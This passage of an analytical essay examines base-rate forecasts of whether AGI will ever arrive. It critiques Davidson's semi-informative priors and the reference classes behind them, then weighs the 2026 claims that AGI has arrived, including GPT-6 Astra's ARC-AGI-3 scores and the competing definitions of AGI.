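|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 11 examples of success, with a median of 75 years | The most informative class, but the list favors successful fields |
| Technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Ten such technologies, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 in ten years | Very little faith in the exact numbers |
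| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Two such transformations in history | Very few examples, possibly none as large as AGI |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Dates on which mathematicians proposed and resolved conjectures | The best data, but the least like AGI |

Davidson combined these by judgment and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He also says he chose the four classes because he could get a number out of them, not because they were the most relevant to AGI.

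Davidson's 11 examples of success, like the entries in a book of experts' blunders, include only things that arrived. Their median time to success, 75 years, therefore doesn't account for fields that are still trying. Six of the 11 had succeeded by year 75. If another 11 fields have been at work for over 75 years without success, the share that succeeded by then is 6 out of 22, or 27%, rather than about half. Under Davidson's rule, a 50% chance of success within 75 years implies a *p* of about 1/76, while a 27% chance implies about 1/200. He tried to allow for this bias in his conservative estimate, which assumes only a 25% chance of success in 100 years, but he had no count of the unfinished fields from which to work out how large the allowance should be.

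The technologies of 2020 are free of survivorship bias, since nobody had built any of them yet. Davidson uses them to check his method. If the rule gave a high probability to every field with an ambitious aim, it would predict more major breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. (Ten technologies at 1/100 a year would produce about one success in ten years, not half of one. His looser limit presumably allows for the years in which those fields have already failed.) But the limit is based on what he expects of the next ten years, not on observed outcomes.

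For transformations of work and society, Davidson counts those that happened, whether or not anyone had predicted them. This gives a sensible upper limit on the probability of AGI, because AGI is one such transformation and can't be more likely than the whole class. But the count doesn't show what share of *predicted* transformations failed to happen.

### Which conjectures become notable

The figure of 1/170 rests on AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020). In 2014 AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. It updated the list in 2020 and plotted a Kaplan–Meier curve. The curve closely fits a constant yearly chance of resolution, with half of the conjectures still open after about 100 years.

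AI Impacts limits this result to conjectures that people remember as notable, and warns that various biases probably distort it. Davidson says, correctly, that nobody explicitly selected these conjectures for difficulty, but their difficulty may have helped make them notable.

A conjecture can become notable by staying open. The Riemann hypothesis is famous partly because nobody has proved it since 1859, whereas a conjecture proved within a month becomes a theorem, and few people remember that it was ever a conjecture. Both effects make the yearly chance of a solution, as estimated from the list, too low. A conjecture can also become notable by being solved, especially by a method that wins prizes. A minor question from 1850 that mathematicians lost interest in probably has no Wikipedia page, much as the ideas of 1508 that were never built have no histories. Leaving out such questions makes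 the estimate too high.

The list alone doesn't show whether solved conjectures are over-represented, but the answer affects the estimated chance that a conjecture is solved in a given year. Half of the listed conjectures that are 100 years old are still open. If a solved conjecture is twice as likely as an open one to be on Wikipedia, then two-thirds of all conjectures that age are open, and the yearly chance is about 1/250. If an open conjecture is twice as likely to be listed, only a third are open, and the yearly chance is about 1/90.

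If Davidson's rule starts from an annual chance of 1/170, it also underestimates how many conjectures are resolved within a century. A constant chance of 1/170 would leave about 55% open, but the rule lowers the chance after every failure, so it leaves 63% open. AI Impacts found that half were still open after a century, and to match that the rule would have to start at about 1/100.

A conjecture also counts as resolved when someone proves it false. For example, a counterexample disproved Leonhard Euler's 1769 conjecture about sums of powers in 1966. The equivalent for AGI would be a proof that nobody can build it, which a forecaster should hardly count as AGI arriving.

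A list made today would face another selection effect. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says that AI models are very good at searching big lists of problems for easy ones, and describes the results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". AI Impacts' method handles this fairly well, because a conjecture that an AI system fails to solve stays on the list as open, whereas a list compiled from reports of what AI has solved would omit it. And if machines now try thousands of problems a week, a year of mathematics in 2026 is a different kind of trial from a year in 1926.

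### Why the rule leaves nothing for "never"

To get the chance that AGI is still missing after several more years, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Write *B* for 1/*p* − 1. After *n* failed years, the next year fails with probability (*B* + *n*)/(*B* + *n* + 1), the one after it with probability (*B* + *n* + 1)/(*B* + *n* + 2), and so on. Nearly everything cancels, and for the next *m* years

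chance of no arrival = (*B* + *n*) / (*B* + *n* + *m*)

With *p* at 1/300, *B* is 299, and adding the 70 failed years gives 369. There are 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, so the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then is 369/443, or about 83%.

The 83% is entirely the probability that AGI arrives later, with none of it assigned to AGI never arriving. As *m* grows, the result falls toward zero. It is 50% after another 369 years and less than 4% after 10,000. Under the rule, the true yearly chance can be arbitrarily small but has no probability of being exactly zero, and any yearly chance above zero eventually leads to success if people keep trying for long enough. Even a skeptic who sets *p* at one in a million would therefore be certain, according to the rule, that AGI will come.

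The probability that AGI has not been developed approaches zero over time, but it can do so too slowly for the limit to matter to most people. When Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, and assumes that the number of researchers stops growing in 2100, trials become rarer because each 1% is a larger amount of work. In that version, the probability that AGI has still not been developed after 1.2 million years of effort is 28% or 41%, depending on how fast the field grows before 2100.

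The rule also assumes that people keep trying. A year without research doesn't count as a trial, so if everyone gave up for good in 2100, the 83% chance of no success by then would become the chance of no success ever. People have abandoned technologies that worked, such as Concorde and nuclear digging, and it's even easier to abandon one that doesn't work yet.

### A separate weight

To allow properly for the possibility that a technology never arrives, a forecaster has to reserve some probability for that outcome before applying the rule. This is the mixture cure model again, where π is the reserved probability and the rule gives *S*(*t*).

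Failure then raises the weight, because a world in which AGI is impossible was certain to produce 70 years without it, while a world in which the rule holds had only a 299/369 chance, or 81%, of doing so. Start with 20% on "never". The 70 failed years turn it into

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.81) = 0.24

or about 24%. The chance of no AGI by 2100 rises from 83% to about 87%, and slightly more than a quarter of that is now "never" instead of "late".

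Davidson did the same calculation up to 2020 and got 23%. With a higher *p*, the change is much larger. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had a one in ten chance each year, and put 20% on its being impossible, should have raised that 20% to 67% by 2020. Davidson finds such a large change implausible, which he considers a strong reason to keep *p* below 1/20. At 1/300, reserving the 20% lowers his probability of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.2%.

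In his final forecast, Davidson intuitively gave 10% weight to AGI being impossible in the central and optimistic versions, and 20% in the pessimistic one. He argues that the weight should be fairly small because most of the relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle, and because human beings show that general intelligence can exist. Neither reason applies to the philosopher's stone, which is part of his reply to the worry that his method would make any crazy event look likely.

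The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed the report before publication, begins *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by remarking that a less than ideal math paper scatters its key assumptions, so readers have to dig for them. Davidson puts one assumption about AGI never arriving in a footnote. He considers the view that AGI takes so many independent breakthroughs that a century of work has a negligible chance of achieving it, and he allows for this view by raising his weight on impossibility. His 10% weight therefore covers some worlds in which AGI is possible but very hard, though it doesn't explicitly cover worlds in which people could build AGI but decide not to.

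A non-arrival rate from past technologies could replace this intuition, and it would affect the odds of "never" far more than the 70 years of failure do. Those years multiply the odds by 369/299, or about 1.23. If misses are three times as likely as hits to appear on the list of past technologies, that multiplies the odds by 3, as much as about 600 years of failure would.

The calculation needs an estimate of the share of technologies that will never arrive. Grading a list once can't provide this, because some unrealized topics are only late. In the Japanese surveys, about 29% of topics were unrealized after twenty years under lenient grading. Using 29% in the calculation instead of 20% gives 34% after the failed years, but this counts lateness twice, because the rule already allows for it.

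### "Feasible" before and after the fact

Davidson's most important class includes only *feasible* technologies. If "feasible" means "turned out to be possible", the class can't be used to estimate the risk that a technology is impossible, because it excludes the impossible ones. Suppose that 12 of 20 grand technical aims from 1900 have been achieved. If a compiler drops 5 of the 8 failures, judging that they were never really feasible, 3 failures remain out of 15 aims, and the failure rate falls from 40% to 20%.

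Davidson anticipated this. His supplement on this class, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts claim that it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion claim that it may be possible within some decades. Both conditions concern what experts say in advance, so a technology can meet them and still fail. He thinks AGI meets both, although he acknowledges that some AI researchers consider it a pipe dream.

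The definition is good, but it has to apply to the past cases as well as to AGI. That would mean going back to, say, 1900, finding everything that experts then thought possible, and tracking what became of all of it. Davidson's 11 examples don't come from a search of this kind.

Experts can judge the feasibility of some things very well in advance, as when they judge that perpetual motion is infeasible. The Japanese surveys are a rough test of how well they judge other technologies. Many of the surveys' topics would presumably meet Davidson's two conditions, yet the non-arrival rates show that expert approval is far from guaranteeing that a technology will arrive on time. Most of the topics were also far smaller than AGI, which probably made them easier to judge.

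The existence of human beings is better evidence than a poll, since it shows that general intelligence, unlike perpetual motion, is physically possible. But it doesn't show that people can build it at a reasonable price, and Davidson's definition of AGI includes a limit on cost. The Sun proves that fusion works, but fusion power is still late. Physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from other metals in particle accelerators, so the alchemists' aim was feasible, but not at a reasonable price.

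A critic can also object that whoever picks the classes can determine the forecast. Some of Davidson's reviewers suggested a class of "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, cheap gold from lead and flying to the Moon. AGI can be described so that it fits either this class or Davidson's class of 11 successes. In the reviewers' class, only the flight to the Moon has happened, so 5 of the 6 ambitions, or 83%, have not been achieved. With that as the starting weight on "never", the 70 failed years would raise it to about 86%. With Davidson's 11 successes, the starting weight would be zero, and no number of failed years could raise it.

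The objection applies to *p* as well. The chance of no AGI by 2100 is 62% at 1/50, the highest figure from his four classes, and 98% at 1/3000, the lowest. Davidson admits that words like "ambitious" and "serious" leave his classes vague. He says he tried to include classes that could push the result either way, which is some protection, but also that he sometimes adjusted the inputs to make the resulting probabilities look reasonable. That's a respectable way to make one's beliefs consistent, but it means the final 8% partly reflects what he already found believable.

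For further research, Davidson suggests listing predicted technologies, perhaps from 1850 to 1920, that seemed highly ambitious or crazy at the time, and counting how many came true. The list would have the same problem with hindsight as the term "feasible". Radio doesn't seem crazy now, so whoever compiles the list would have to learn what seemed crazy in 1850 or 1900 from people writing then.

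## Whether AGI has already arrived

Davidson's rule counts every year since 1956 as a failure, but some people think 2026 was a success. In February, four academics argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. In September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If they are right, nobody needs a base rate to estimate whether AGI will ever arrive. Whether they are right depends largely on the standard for arrival, and forecasters can apply a base rate to AGI only if they judge AGI and the past technologies by the same standard.

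### Four definitions and their tests

Some definitions of AGI come with a test and a forecast or score. The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses a much more demanding definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems from 0% to 100%.

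| Definition | What one system has to do | Latest forecast or score |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a typed Turing test, answer common-sense questions, do well on the SAT mathematics test, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge | Median of August 2028, as of July 2026 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to catch it out, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming | Median of October 2032, as of July 2026 |
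| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform the 90th percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 80% chance that most panelists will agree it exists before 2100; if they do, a median of 2050 |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Match a well-educated adult in ten cognitive abilities | 57% for GPT-5 |

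Neither of Metaculus's tests requires a system to be able to hold down a job. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds the second test both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might help with scientific research well before it could build the model car. But a system could pass without being able to do most remote work, because the test doesn't cover long projects or new scientific ideas.

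In August 2025, the median forecast for weakly general AI was April 2027. Eleven months later it was August 2028, although AI had been improving quickly. Most of this shift may have come from early dates passing rather than from forecasters becoming more pessimistic. In August 2025 they put a quarter of their probability on dates before January 9, 2026, and the question was still open after that date. Removing that quarter and leaving the rest alone moves the median to the old 62.5th percentile, which is around November 2028 if the probability was spread evenly between the old median and upper quartile.

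A technology may already have arrived while its Metaculus question is still open. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Metaculus leaves the decision to the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities. The judges could therefore decide in 2028 that weakly general AI had arrived in 2026.

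Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on ability tests. Each ability is worth 10%, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Their website lists scores for only these two models, so the latest is for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and there is none for Astra.

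Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that can't retain anything new could still score 90%, and Reynolds asks whether it could really be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes the use of a simple average. These objections matter for how close a score of 57% is to AGI, but much less for whether AGI has arrived, because a system that scores 100% has no weak abilities for the average to obscure.

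*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, points out that psychological theory fixed the definition's ten abilities beforehand, so nobody can quietly drop the ones that a new system is bad at. Most definitions of AGI lack this advantage. The framework also notes that it is unclear whether a system that acts only when prompted is good enough.

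The scored definition is much easier to meet than the institute's. Hendrycks and colleagues describe theirs as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A well-educated adult meets it by definition, but no person meets the institute's, because nobody is better than 90% of lawyers, 90% of accountants and 90% of the people in every other desk job.

### What the other 20% means

The institute's 80% is the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. The remaining 20% covers three outcomes: AGI arrives after 2100, it arrives earlier but a majority of panelists don't agree that it has, or it never arrives. A forecaster who gives 10% to the first and 4% to the second has 6% left for AGI never arriving.

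The dates in the survey show how much of the 20% could reflect agreement coming after 2100. The experts' median forecasts, conditional on agreement before 2100, give a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% chance of agreement before 2100 gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, later than the conditional median of 2050. This calculation treats the medians of several questions as one person's forecast, which is only roughly right.

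The chance that the panel has not yet agreed halves from 40% in 2065 to 20% in 2100. If it kept halving every 35 years, it would be 10% in 2135 and below 3% in 2200, leaving no probability that the panel never agrees. The survey is also consistent with a 15% chance that the panel never agrees because, like a list graded only once, it has no later dates that could distinguish the two possibilities.

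The institute's definition makes lasting disagreement fairly likely. A system has to beat strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so half the panel could still doubt that it beats judges or kindergarten teachers long after everyone else had stopped arguing. The panel could also make the opposite mistake and agree too early that AGI has arrived.

Metaculus's remainders are much smaller. In the same August 2025 forecast, 2.3% of the probability for weakly general AI fell after 2200. In a February 2025 forecast for the first general AI system, 1.7% fell after 2199. These figures also combine "late" with "never", and they are small partly because the tests are easier and the forecasts cover another century. The choice of forecasters matters too. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with excellent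 records at predicting political events, used the same definition as Metaculus and gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2048, though that was before ChatGPT changed many people's minds.

### The claims of 2026

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where philosophers discussed the commentary. Chen and colleagues think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and that people should judge machines as they judge each other, by what they say and do.

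Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's description of their argument for the University of California. The first is ordinary conversation, which Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. The second is expert work, such as solving PhD-level problems in several fields and winning gold medals at olympiads. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues claim that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly all humans. In one Turing test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

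Chen and colleagues' standard for AGI is no lower than Turing's, which was a high one for decades. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that people considered passing his test nearly impossible. But Chen and colleagues do set a lower standard than more recent definitions. Davidson required AGI to cost no more than a human, and OpenAI's founding charter requires "highly autonomous systems". Chen and colleagues drop both conditions, arguing that profitability is not intelligence and that an oracle who only answers questions could still be intelligent.

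In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Daniel Story accused them of lowering their standard partway through the argument. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, they call that requirement biased in favor of humans. Another philosopher, Will Conner, thought they had dismissed autonomy far too quickly. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters when counting technologies, because general intelligence is a property a machine may have, while the AGI people predicted was usually supposed to do people's work.

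Tim Maudlin raised a deeper objection, that behavior alone can never be enough to establish intelligence. In principle, a table that listed a reply to every possible input could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. If he is right, none of the four tests above measures intelligence. His objection matters less for a reference class of technologies, because graders count machine translation as having arrived without asking whether the program understands Russian.

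Huang's position is harder to assess because his definition keeps changing. HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit* recalls that in 2023 he described AGI as software that does reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence, and expected it within five years. In spring 2026 he said that AGI was already here, and R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. That is a much narrower achievement, though it demands more independence. By September he had made his second announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he gave no definition this time, so nobody can say whether he had changed his standard.

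Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in the spring that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, which he said would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. In September he said, "I do think we're there." GPT-6 Astra is certainly better than the models he had in the spring. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step work. Unless those tests are much harder than ordinary office work, Astra doesn't reach the level he described, and he seems to have relaxed his standard for AGI a little.

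OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra is AGI. Its charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks is relevant to that definition. On October 28, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for Astra, so it was still unclear whether the model met OpenAI's definition.

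### One model, two scores

Much of the excitement about Astra came from a single benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It also reports a score of 99.9% in a setup that uses OpenAI's own memory features and preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

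ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had expected people to stay ahead on efficiency, measured by the number of moves a player needs. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the games' levels, but ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them in the standard setup, and Astra did not do so.

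ARC Prize says it warned at the launch in March that a perfect score would not prove AGI. If that is right, it hasn't raised the bar in response to Astra. But its next benchmarks may do so, because it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, and the ordinary people who served as its human baseline would probably do badly on both. The series is meant to find what AI still can't do, so failing one of its tests can be evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, but passing one only leads to another test.

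Many reports also made a false comparison between the two setups, setting Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did the same. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. TNW also quotes Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

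### Whether Marcus raised the bar

Gary Marcus replied to Huang on the day of the announcement. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he argued that declaring AGI without defining it confuses the debate, that Astra falls short of the usual definitions, and that high scores on some benchmarks don't show general ability. The first criticism clearly applies to Huang. Other researchers support the third, and some warn in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that Astra's scores depend on heavily optimized prompts.

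Marcus's evidence for the second point is a list of ten criteria he drew up with policy researcher Miles Brundage. He estimates that Astra meets one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The list comes from a bet he and Brundage made in late 2024, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra. But it includes Nobel-caliber discoveries and Pulitzer-caliber books, which belong in the third tier of Chen and colleagues. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult and criticizes the shifting criteria for AGI. He thus judged Astra by the stricter of two standards he had already endorsed. Astra might well fail the other too, but nobody has published its score on it.

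For decades, people have raised the standard for machine intelligence after machines met it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess was a stand-in for thinking until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and then mattered much less. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people do this to keep intelligence for themselves. That is sometimes true, but a champion chess program may be unable to play checkers, and someone who learns this has a good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. One reasonable check is whether the new requirement was written down before the machine passed the old test, as ARC Prize's caveat and Marcus's list both were.

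### Matching the standards

Machine translation shows why AGI and past technologies should be judged by the same standard. It would be on almost any list of predicted technologies that have arrived, because millions of people have it on their phones and it is useful despite its mistakes. By that standard, AGI has arguably arrived too, since millions of people use a program that converses, writes code and solves mathematics problems, though it also makes mistakes. The institute's definition of AGI is far stricter. An equivalent test would require a translation program to outperform the 90th percentile professional translator on at least 90% of what translators do. A grader who applied such a strict test to every old prediction would conclude that many familiar technologies have not arrived.

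In the Japanese surveys, about 29% of topics were missing under lenient grading and 82% under strict grading. Combining each rate with each way of judging AGI gives four results:

| | AGI judged leniently | AGI judged strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Class graded leniently | The class rate is 29%, but AGI has arguably arrived, so the chance of "never" is close to zero | 29% is too low |
| Class graded strictly | 82% is far too high for something that may already exist | 82%, including technologies that are only late |

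Enthusiasts tend to point out that most predicted technologies turned up in some form, and conclude that a machine better than nearly every professional will too. Skeptics tend to treat the fact that few predictions have come true in full as evidence against the claim that AI has reached some modest version of human-level intelligence. Both are mistakes, because they take a base rate for one standard of success and apply it to a claim that uses another. What the systems can do is much better evidence about the modest claim than any base rate.

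Someone who accepts that AGI has arrived in the lenient sense can slightly lower the 82% figure for the strict sense. The 29% of topics that were not even partially realized no longer resemble AGI, so they are excluded. Of all topics, 18% were fully realized and 53% only partially, so the incomplete share of the remaining 71% is 53/71, or about 75%. As before, this is only an upper bound on the probability that AGI never arrives in the strict sense.

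Even the matched strict figure may be too low for the institute's AGI. Most of the Japanese topics described a single device or treatment, while the institute requires AGI to be superior in every desk job and to stay within a price limit. None of the lists of past predictions in the earlier cases has enough entries this ambitious to calculate a rate for them.
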